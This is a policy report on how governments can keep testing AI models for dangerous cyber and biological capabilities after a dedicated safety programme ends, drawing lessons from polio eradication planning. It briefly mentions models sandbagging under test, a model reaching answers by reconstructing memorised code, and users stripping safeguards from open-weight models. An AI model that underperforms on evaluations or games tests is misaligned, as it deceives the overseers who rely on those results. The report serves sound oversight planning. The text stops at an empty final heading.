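# Monitoring Dual-Use AI Capabilities After a Dedicated Safety Programme Ends

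## What is monitored and how programmes end

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that serves legitimate work and could also help someone cause serious harm. In recent years, governments and AI companies have set up dedicated programmes, with their own staff, budget and mandate, to test whether new models can break into computer networks or help with a biological or chemical weapon. Such a programme can close, merge into a larger organisation or run out of money while the models it was testing stay in use. Somebody then has to decide which tests continue, who runs them and with what resources.

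### Dual-use capabilities and how testers measure them

Finding flaws in software is the clearest cyber example of a dual-use capability. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An attacker with the same model could have searched for the same flaws.

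Troubleshooting failed laboratory work in biology is also a dual-use skill. A model that can tell a vaccine researcher why her cultures keep dying can give similar advice to someone growing a pathogen as a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on written biology and chemistry questions, drafting laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. AISI reports that the best models are now far above this expert level in biology and approaching it in chemistry, but that knowledge alone does not match the help a trained researcher gives in the laboratory.

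Capability evaluations like these are structured tests of what an AI system can do, including with tools and skilled prompting. AISI's hardest cyber evaluation so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research domains and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

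That result came from a model working alone, so it does not measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to comparable groups with and without the model, then subtracting the second group's success rate from the first's. If 12 of 40 novices finish with the model and 4 of 40 finish without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. AISI did not measure this with Zero Energy, as Help Net Security notes, so the test does not show how much the models would help a human attacker. A high score does not guarantee a large uplift, because a model can answer every question correctly and add nothing for an expert who already knew the answers. A model can also fail alone at a long task that it would finish with a competent person steering it.

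### Monitoring, verification and containment

Monitoring is repeated observation to detect when a dangerous capability appears or spreads. For example, AISI tested successive OpenAI models on the same simulated network and found that GPT-6 Astra could break into it, while GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

Verification is independent checking that what a developer or state declares is true and complete. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI declared that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level in its own safety framework for models that can, among other things, plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. An outsider has to run its own tests to check such a declaration. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities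 across a range of targets, but did not show that it could break into fully hardened ones. AISI's result on Zero Energy, a target AISI calls hardened, suggests that it could. The two evaluations used different targets, and a verifier with only one of these results would have judged OpenAI's declaration differently depending on which one it had.

Containment means keeping sensitive material from unauthorised people. For Astra, that material includes the model's weights (its trained parameters) and any version with the cyber safeguards switched off, such as the one AISI tested. The weights of an open-weight model cannot be contained, because anyone can download them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on unmonitored private machines, and that the developer cannot withdraw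 the model.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that came out of an international conference, uses these words differently. In its glossary, verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and monitoring falls under "control".

### Who does the work now

Developers test their own models before release and sometimes test their rivals' models after release, as Anthropic did with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. The best-documented government body is AISI, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. The two jointly assessed another Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Outside evaluators include Irregular and the research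 non-profits METR and Epoch AI.

Regulators play a smaller part in the testing itself. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, a comprehensive regulation, with AISI's pre-release testing and the companies' voluntary commitments, and treats the commitments as the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. Testing that depends on goodwill and a small budget can stop without any law being repealed. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that when the UK government announced new protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers. The pattern extends beyond Britain. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews 24 countries and finds most of them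 relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in evaluation and verification.

### Four ways a programme ends

A programme may end because it reached its goal. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, so vaccination against the disease was no longer needed. An equivalent goal for AI testing is hard to identify, since testers can infer little about the next model from a clean result for the current one.

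A larger organisation may absorb the work. In 1999 the United States closed its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and moved the agency's duties into the State Department. After such a merger the tasks still formally exist, but whether they continue in practice depends on the priority the new organisation gives them.

A programme may lose its money or staff while its task remains. PREDICT, a US-funded programme that looked for animal viruses capable of infecting people, lost its funding in 2019 after ten years, though such viruses still existed.

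Lastly, a body may stay open, often under the same name, but lose a function. This ending is the easiest to miss, because the website, staff list and official mandate can all look much as before. The American centre, though renamed, is an example. It has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although it had released an assessment of GLM-5.3 as recently as 17 September. Lost functions can also return. In October 2026 ITPro wrote that AISI had "once again" received access to major US models before their release, which suggests the access had lapsed. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that AISI was by then evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government.

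### A removed hazard and a growing one

The best-developed plans for what happens after a dedicated programme ends come from disease eradication. Planners for the end of the polio campaign assume that the wild virus has stopped circulating. They then have to guard against its return, and each year without it is evidence that they can scale back. By contrast, an AI testing programme that loses support leaves behind a hazard that is still growing, because the best models are becoming more capable and more people can get comparable ones. Any plan for a wind-down, the period in which a programme loses its money, staff or mandate, has to start from this difference. How much the difference matters depends on how fast the hazard grows, and there are estimates of this for cyber capability.

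AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes with a given reliability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the reliability is 80%, and each model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. AISI fitted an exponential curve to the leading models since late 2024 and estimated in February 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. The revision raised the implied annual growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above the curves from both estimates, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend.

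The estimate has some weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them even under the token limit, so this set of tasks can no longer measure the limit of their abilities. But the pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. That study used a 50% success rate, so its time horizons are not comparable with AISI's, but its rate of growth is similar. The exact doubling time is uncertain, but it is much more certain that it has been well under a year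 since 2024.

These curves stop in spring 2026, and the best later evidence is AISI's Zero Energy cybersecurity test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt and in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

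Success on one network is not enough to calculate a growth rate, and this network may have been easier to attack than a real one. It had no human defenders, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services earlier than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Skills also do not all improve together. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but they were nearly level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. AISI calls its result a floor, since more computing power or a human guide could improve on it.

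Monitoring also covers how quickly capabilities spread to open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI compared two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models, which users can reach only through services that the developer controls. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index that Epoch AI compiles, so it is not clear that the gap is still narrowing. For general capability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

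A lag of a few months can mean a wide gap in ability when the leading models are improving fast. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the leading closed models handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the trailing models can. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

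The lag estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so its results probably understate them slightly. Memorised material can also inflate scores. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in public code, the model used code reconstructed from memory in about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models do this too, so the effect on the gap is unclear. Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, that lists 64 or more specialised chips in the serving configuration for Kimi K3, so most people with a copy could not run it.

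Even so, the timescale is short compared with a government budget cycle. If the lag holds, models as capable as the best closed ones on the day a programme shut would be available for download, without dependable safeguards, four to seven months later. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks that open-weight models may reach an ability comparable to what it saw on Zero Energy in 2027. AISI's lag estimate covers only cyber, and it warns against applying the estimate to other capabilities, so planners cannot use it for biology or chemistry.

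## Deciding what must continue and how fast to reduce it

Few programmes have planned their own end in as much detail as the polio campaign, which the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) has run since 1988. GPEI is a partnership of the World Health Organization (WHO), Rotary International, UNICEF, the Gates Foundation, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2026 it completed *Sustaining a Polio-free World*, its plan for the years after eradication. AI planners can borrow the order in which GPEI makes its decisions, but not its timetable.

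### The order of planning in the polio strategy

GPEI first decided what must continue and set this out in its strategy. WHO is now leading the work on how each task moves to national governments and other health bodies. At the same time, the future owners and their funders have to settle who takes each task in the long run, because how a task moves depends partly on who receives it. Once the tasks have moved, the new owners check how well the work is going and revise the list as the risks change. GPEI allows three years for this planning and overlaps it with the end of the eradication campaign, while the old organisation can still help.

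It helps to decide which tasks must continue before choosing who will own them, because planners who begin with the organisation that will take over tend to list what it already does and leave out the awkward tasks. GPEI wrote its technical standards without reference to who would later own them, which guards against this.

The strategy has three goals: to protect populations, to detect and respond to any return of the virus, and to contain the stocks that laboratories and vaccine makers keep. As part of the first goal, all countries must stop routine use of the oral polio vaccine at the same time. The oral vaccine contains weakened live virus, which vaccinated children excrete. Where many people lack immunity, this virus can spread, mutate and cause paralysis again. After the withdrawal, countries would rely on a vaccine made from inactivated virus for at least ten years.

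None of this begins until an independent commission certifies that the last wild virus is gone and that the most common vaccine-derived type has stopped circulating. The fourth draft of GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World*, which contains the detailed schedule, gives an example in which both viruses stop spreading in 2026 and the strategy runs from about 2030 to 2040. GPEI estimates the ten-year cost at US$6.9 billion to US$8.7 billion, depending on how the withdrawal goes.

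| | Low scenario | Medium scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year cost | $6.9 billion | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Withdrawal of the oral vaccine | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Outbreaks at the peak | Few | Up to 7 | Up to 19 |
| Surveillance support starts to fall, except in high-risk countries | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| Transition support (training, data systems, workforce planning) starts to fall | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |

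In the medium scenario, protecting populations costs about $5 billion, detection and response about $2.5 billion, and containment $27 million. Spending averages $1.1 billion a year at first and falls to about $500 million by year ten. GPEI left out the cost of moving to a new governing structure, because nobody has decided what that structure will be.

The draft is inconsistent about when it starts counting years. The cost table appears to count from the start of the strategy, which would mean support starts to fall two or three years after the vaccine's withdrawal. Elsewhere, GPEI has intensive surveillance continuing through the fourth year after withdrawal, about two years later than the cost table implies. The cost table's timing fits GPEI's expectation that new vaccine-derived strains are most likely to emerge in the first two years after withdrawal.

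In some countries the monitoring standard rises before it falls. Polio surveillance teams look for children with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limpness of the limbs, and test their stool for the virus. The condition has other causes, so a working system finds cases even where there is no polio. Polio-free countries that still use the oral vaccine must find at least one non-polio case a year per 100,000 children under 15. After the oral vaccine is withdrawn, GPEI raises this minimum to two, and lowers it to one only when the remaining vaccine-derived types are gone. Cutting surveillance evenly from the first day would weaken it when new strains were most likely.

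### The May 2026 Assembly and the budget cut before it

GPEI's oversight board endorsed the final strategy in March 2026, and in May GPEI presented it to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. GPEI reports, in an article with the same title as the strategy, that several countries spoke in support, including Germany, Norway, Canada and Nigeria. Germany urged governments to start at once because some of the work takes a long time to set up. The People's Health Movement (2026) reports that Turkey and Pakistan stressed that the last stretch of eradication is the most complex. Neither GPEI's article nor its *Closing the final gaps* (2026) mentions a resolution adopting the strategy. Judging by these accounts, governments welcomed the plan but did not bind themselves to carry it out or pay for it.

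The presentation started the three-year planning period, which GPEI had previously expected to begin in 2027 at the earliest. Polio was still an international health emergency at the time. According to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, the targets were to interrupt wild polio in 2026 and to stop outbreaks of the most common vaccine-derived type by 2028.

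GPEI had already announced in October 2025 that its 2026 budget would be cut by 30% and that its eradication strategy, which runs to 2029, was $1.7 billion short (GPEI, 2025). Health Policy Watch's *Polio eradication needs political commitment as conflict makes vaccination impossible* put the gap at $2.3 billion at the time of the Assembly. *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (Rigby, 2025) attributes the shortfall largely to the United States and other wealthy donors cutting back foreign aid. Afghanistan and Pakistan had recorded 36 cases of wild polio that year, and other countries, including Nigeria, had recorded 149 vaccine-derived cases.

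GPEI responded by ranking places by risk. It kept nationwide vaccination campaigns and surveillance in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two countries where wild polio is endemic, and gave priority to outbreak zones in Africa. It chose to do less in lower-risk areas unless an outbreak occurred there. It also planned to stretch supplies by using doses as small as a fifth of the usual one, which studies have found still protect children. These savings did not cover everything, and Rigby quotes Jamal Ahmed, WHO's director of polio eradication, as saying that "certain activities will simply not happen".

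The reductions in year four, five or six of GPEI's long-term strategy are planned for a world without wild polio. GPEI states in the draft that it offers no contingency scenarios for failing to reach the eradication goals, and the strategy has no schedule for a programme that loses 30% of its budget while the virus still spreads. An AI testing programme that loses its support is in much the same position as GPEI in October 2025. Planners for AI therefore cannot use the year numbers, but they can still use the order of decisions and the ranking by risk.

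### The essential functions of an AI testing programme

Planners apply the method to AI by listing the programme's tasks and asking who would be worse off if each one stopped. A task is an essential function if it must continue after the programme ends and no one else performs it. Polio planners put vaccination at the top of their list, and it takes most of their money. An AI testing body has no counterpart to vaccination, because developers build the safeguards and the owners of computer networks fix the flaws in them. Its essential functions are detecting dangers, telling people about them and keeping dangerous material secure.

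The table covers seven functions. The legal basis varies between countries. The entries on harm are judgements that draw, where possible, on AISI's cyber estimates of a 4.7-month doubling time and an open-weight lag of four to seven months.

| Function | Who uses it | Legal basis | Resources | Harm after 3 months | Harm after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers choosing safeguards; ministers; security agencies | Voluntary access in Britain; the EU AI Act puts a testing duty on developers of the most capable models | Early access to models, skilled testers, computing power | A major model may come out with only its developer's own tests behind it | Leading models may handle cyber tasks nearly six times as long as those in the last test |
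| Watching open-weight and foreign models | Network defenders; security agencies | Testers need no special power to download public weights, but must respect the licence | Servers for very large models (64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3) | The estimate of how far these models trail goes out of date | Models as capable as the best closed ones at the start of the pause may have been public for five to eight months |
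| Receiving incident reports | Investigators; other developers with the same weakness; test designers | The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with the most capable models; rules elsewhere vary | A few staff, a secure channel, confidentiality rules | Related incidents look like isolated ones | People stop reporting, and a successor starts without a record |
| Renewing tests | The testers | Usually none beyond the programme's mandate | Subject experts and engineers; AISI spent five months building Zero Energy | Little visible harm | Strong models pass every test, so the scores no longer separate them |
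| Warning decision-makers | Ministers; security agencies; operators of essential services | The programme's mandate and secrecy rules | Senior staff with security clearance and direct contacts | An urgent finding arrives late or through the press | Officials plan around a picture that is a year old |
| Publishing | Researchers; small firms; parliaments; other governments | Usually at the programme's discretion | Writers and a security review | Small, if private warnings continue | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is still testing |
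| Guarding sensitive material | Developers that supplied models; the public | Contracts with developers; secrecy and data law | Secure storage, access records, a named custodian | One leak can cause permanent harm | The same risk, with fewer people who know what is in storage |

Which functions matter most depends on how long the pause lasts. During a three-month pause, a manager could stop renewing the tests with almost no effect. Over a year, that choice could ruin the testing too, because the results would no longer distinguish one strong model from another. Publishing is safer to suspend for a short time, provided that the people who need urgent warnings still get them. But outsiders would lose an easy way to check on the programme, as they have with the American centre since it stopped publishing its research.

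It is never safe to pause the guarding of sensitive material, because nobody can undo a leak of model weights or hazardous test answers. Guarding also costs much less than testing. Containment takes about 0.4% of the polio budget in the medium scenario, though AI material may cost more or less than that to protect.

The legal basis affects what a smaller programme can still do. In Britain, testing before release depends on developers' cooperation, and an agreement with one body may not pass automatically to its successor. Testers can still study open-weight models after publication, even if the developer stops cooperating. This cannot replace testing before release, because a warning after publication comes too late to stop the weights from spreading.

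The functions also depend on each other. A good channel to ministers is useless without recent findings to send through it, and test designers use incident reports to decide which attacks to imitate next. Cutting one of the seven functions may therefore remove more than a seventh of their combined value.

### How much clean tests prove

A run of clean results is an obvious argument for cutting back. How much it proves depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability, before any tests, that a model has the dangerous capability. Let s be the test sensitivity, which is the probability that a test detects the capability when it is present. Let n be the number of independent tests, all of them clean. A model with the capability gets past one test with probability 1 − s, and past all of them with probability (1 − s)^n. If a model without the capability always passes, the probability that the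 capability is present despite the clean results is:

p(1 − s)^n / [p(1 − s)^n + 1 − p]

The values p = 0.2, s = 0.6 and n = 4 are illustrative, not measured from any real model. With these values, 2,000 of 10,000 models have the capability. Each test misses 40% of the models with the capability that are still passing, so 800 pass the first test, 320 pass the first two, 128 pass the first three and about 51 pass all four. The 8,000 models without the capability pass every test. A model that passes all four tests therefore has about a 0.6% chance (51 in 8,051) of having the capability.

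Much of this reassurance depends on the tests being independent. All four could miss the capability for the same reason. The testers may have used the same weak prompts or left out the same tool each time, or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability under test. The four results would then provide no more evidence than one. That would leave 800 dangerous models among 8,800, so the chance that a remaining model is dangerous would be about 9%.

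The truth may well lie between these two cases. Suppose that every test of a given kind misses the same one in ten dangerous models, and that each test catches two-thirds of the rest. The average sensitivity is still 0.6, but four clean results leave a 2.7% chance that the capability is present, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring that chance below 2.4%.

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance that the capability is present after four clean tests |
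|---|---|
| p = 0.2, s = 0.6, independent tests | 0.6% |
| As above, but with a prior of p = 0.5 | 2.5% |
| As above, with one dangerous model in ten defeating every test (p = 0.2) | 2.7% |
| Weaker independent tests, s = 0.3 (p = 0.2) | 5.7% |
| All four tests miss for the same reason (p = 0.2, s = 0.6) | 9.1% |

The higher prior matters because each generation of models is more likely to have a given skill than the one before. Four clean tests would therefore give less assurance about next year's model than about this year's, even if the tests' sensitivity, s, stayed the same. If a programme stops renewing its tests, s can also fall, for instance because new models use methods of attack that the old tests do not cover.

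A small programme may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of test than from adding another like those it already runs. For example, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on a different target and found an ability that Irregular's tests had not revealed.

All these figures describe a model on the day of its last test. Over the longer term, developers will release new models, and any of them could have the capability. Suppose the chance that an available model has it starts near zero, and each month there is a 5% chance that a new model brings it. The chance that at least one available model has the capability is then about 14% after three months without tests, and about 46% (1 − 0.95^12) after a year.

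The 5% monthly probability is also illustrative, and AISI's growth estimates do not give a monthly probability for any particular capability. At 2% a month, the figure after a year would be about 22%, and at 10% it would be about 72%. The age of the last test can matter more than its quality. At 5% a month, a programme that stopped testing with 9% doubt would have 51% doubt a year later, and one that stopped with 0.6% doubt would have 46%.

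### Why AI has no equivalent of a polio certificate

For polio, GPEI cites a 1996 analysis by Eichner and Dietz, which found that after five years without a detected case, the chance of undetected transmission is between 0.1% and 1%. The 0.6% in the AI example falls inside that range, but it comes from invented inputs and applies to one model on one day.

Poliovirus can circulate for several years without paralysing anyone, but it has to keep infecting people to survive, so each year without a case makes a hidden chain of infections less likely. A new AI model can be dangerous even if no earlier model was, because its developer can train it after every existing model has passed its tests, and it can have skills that none of them had.

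Polio teams can also check whether their surveillance works when there is no polio to find, because sudden paralysis has other causes and some cases are always expected. If a district stops reporting those cases, the absence of polio reports there means little. AI testers have no such background rate. They can run a test on a model known to have the capability and see whether the test detects it. This check is useful, but it does not show whether the test would catch a different model that hides its ability.

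The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication oversees certification with national and regional bodies. Its criteria include adequate surveillance, access to an accredited laboratory and containment of the virus. Certification can be slow. The last detected case of wild type 2 polio was in 1999, and the commission confirmed the virus's eradication in 2015. In 2022 the commission replaced the fixed three-year wait before certifying eradication of wild type 1 with a flexible wait of at least two years, and it now also considers the quality of surveillance and the groups that surveillance may miss. AI has no comparable standard for monitoring and no commission to apply one.

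Polio surveillance continues after certification. GPEI expects to need it indefinitely, because population immunity wanes and a late outbreak could spread further than an early one. However, GPEI expects the virus to become less likely to return over time, whereas the AI hazard is growing.

The closest AI equivalent is a dated statement about one model. It can record that particular testers, with particular tools and a stated amount of computing power, did not find the capability. It does not cover the next release, and it should lapse when the developer changes the model or when users get better tools for it.

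### When a reduction is defensible

A budget cut is not evidence that the risk has fallen. GPEI learned this after countries withdrew the type 2 component of the oral vaccine in 2016. The number of new vaccine-derived strains in the first year was at the high end of what models had predicted. One of GPEI's lessons was that "Epidemiology, not resource constraints, should determine guidelines", yet nine years later it had to cut its own work for lack of money. If a lack of money forces a cut in AI testing, the decision-makers should record the cut as a risk they are accepting, and state which function will stop and for how long.

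Testers should cut the tests least likely to change anyone's decision. They could do less testing of models clearly weaker than ones they have already assessed, or drop tests that repeat a developer's own methods on the same targets. They should keep testing the leading closed models and the strongest open-weight ones, much as GPEI kept its work in the places with the greatest risk. But a country's polio risk usually changes over years, while a single release can move a developer's model from the middle of the field to the front, so an AI programme has to redo its ranking with each major release.

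The remaining testing must be good enough to support a decision. At a minimum, the programme needs two kinds of test that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and a recent check that each can detect the capability in a model known to have it. A body that can afford only one kind of test can still do useful work, but it should not make further cuts on the grounds that repeated tests have not found the capability.

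Every test result that finds no dangerous capability also needs an expiry date. In the illustrative case with a 5% monthly risk, the chance that some model has the capability passes 10% early in the third month after the last tests. Planners can choose a different monthly risk or accept a limit above 10%, but they should do so before the pause begins. A twelve-month pause in cyber testing is hard to defend given AISI's figures. Those figures do not cover biology and chemistry, where the safe length of a pause is unknown, and this uncertainty is a poor reason to choose a long pause.

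Steps that are hard to reverse should come last. GPEI warns that manufacturers would find it extremely difficult to restart production of the oral vaccine, so it wants stockpiles and at least two suppliers in place for outbreaks after the vaccine is withdrawn. An AI programme can usually rent computing power again, but rebuilding a team, regaining a developer's trust or replacing a secret test that has leaked may take much longer. Where there is a choice, the programme should cut its computing budget before making cuts that put any of these at risk.

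Lastly, the programme needs to agree in advance what would bring the work back. GPEI's lower-risk areas get attention again if an outbreak occurs, and countries that leave its priority list for transition support stay on a watch list for three years. For AI, the trigger could be a model that solves the hardest current test, an open-weight model that matches a closed one already judged dangerous, or the loss of early access to a major developer's models. Someone must have the authority to act and money in reserve, since a new budget request could take too long.

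## Choosing the public body that takes over

A list of essential functions is of little use until a permanent organisation agrees to perform them. Most governments have four kinds of candidate for this receiving body: a standards agency, an intelligence agency, a regulator with enforcement powers, or several agencies that each oversee one sector.

None of them suits an AI testing programme in every respect. The testers need early access to models, the legal power to compel it if a developer refuses, and salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. The body must be able to keep secrets, but it should also be free to reach and publish conclusions that ministers dislike. The table gives a judgement of how well a typical body of each kind would meet these needs, though individual agencies vary a good deal.

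| | Standards agency | Intelligence agency | Regulator | Several sector agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary, but developers want its help against spies | Can demand it | Mainly products sold in their own sector |
| Legal power | None over developers | Little power to stop a release | Can order changes and impose fines | Strong within each sector |
| Technical pay and skills | Good at measurement; civil service pay | Strong in cyber; slow to hire | Strong in law; often short of engineers | Deep subject knowledge; few AI specialists |
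| Secrecy | Moderate | Strong | Moderate, since courts may review its decisions | Uneven |
| Independence | Depends on ministers' restraint | Close to government, and may want the capability itself | Often protected by law | Varies; some grow close to their industry |
| Ability to publish | Normal practice | Rare | Publishes decisions, withholds details | Normal for product decisions |

### Standards agencies and sector agencies

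A standards agency measures but does not punish, so developers have less reason to hide awkward results from it. It also publishes methods that companies, universities and other governments can use, so some of the monitoring could survive even if the agency later lost its own team.

The American centre, CAISI, is part of a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but says that neither federal officials nor AI companies have a legal duty to listen to them. The centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it, and Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on that decision. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the centre's funding at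 about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. A standards agency with more money and a friendlier government might do better, and a bill in Congress would write the centre's role into law, but neither change would oblige a minister to act on a test result.

Sector agencies already have legal powers, and their staff know what harm looks like in their field. Rost, who rated six ways of overseeing AI, gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) his top mark for accountability, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement. Manufacturers must give the FDA evidence, advisory committees debate it, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI.

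Most of those devices do one narrow job that reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI. A general-purpose model is harder to assign to an agency. Nobody sells it as a medical device or a power-grid control system, so its most dangerous ability may fall outside every agency's remit. Rost found a related problem with the software that some American courts use in sentencing. Because states choose their own tools, one failure cannot affect the whole country, but no organisation monitors the tools across states or collects incidents in a standard form. Sector agencies are better suited to helping design the tests and receiving the warnings than to running the tests.

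### The case for classified testing

An intelligence agency can build tests from material that an open laboratory could not hold, such as details of unfixed software flaws and evidence of what hostile states and criminal groups are trying to do. Its tests can therefore show whether a model helps with the attacks that worry defenders most, whereas a public test may cover only well-known techniques.

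Secrecy also keeps a test useful for longer. In a held-out test, the testers keep the questions and answers secret so that developers cannot train models on them. An agency used to guarding secrets is less likely to let such a test leak. It can also study models with their safeguards turned off, in buildings designed to resist espionage, and can offer developers help with security in return for access. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that companies may need help from intelligence and security agencies to protect their model weights from foreign states.

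The main drawback is that nobody outside the agency can rerun a classified test to find mistakes in it. A hospital's network manager also cannot act on a warning that she is not cleared to read. An agency that breaks into foreign networks has a conflict of interest, because it may prefer to keep a new method of attack for its own use. Requiring security clearance also shrinks the pool of recruits, since many AI researchers are foreign nationals.

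These objections count against putting the whole programme inside an intelligence agency, but the case for classifying part of it is still strong. A civilian body could run most of the tests and publish whether a model passed a given threshold, while a small team with security clearance handled the tests based on secret material. Britain has some of the links this would require. AISI's former interim director had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and AISI works with GCHQ's cyber arm, the National Cyber Security Centre. According to a British government press release, in October 2026 the two were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

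### Legal power and the EU AI Office

If a regulator takes over, a developer cannot end the testing by withdrawing its voluntary cooperation. Belfield describes how a regulator's powers might grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government of their largest training runs, then submit risk assessments and accept audits of their data centres, and eventually need permission to release a model.

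The European Union has already given a public body some of the powers needed. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to its guidance, developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials can learn about a model before it launches.

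The EU AI Office's legal design would help in a wind-down because the AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Commission set up the office by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act came into force. If a later Commission merged or closed the office, developers would keep their duties and the Commission would keep its powers, but it would still need people who could use them.

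Those people are in short supply. Shortly before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has since been hiring, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the 40 safety staff, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. At least two of the office's staff also left for Britain's AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

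Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), explained why staffing matters in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalling that laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The EU has given its AI inspectors far stronger powers than Britain has given AISI, but Britain has hired more technical experts.

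### AISI after its move to the Cabinet Office

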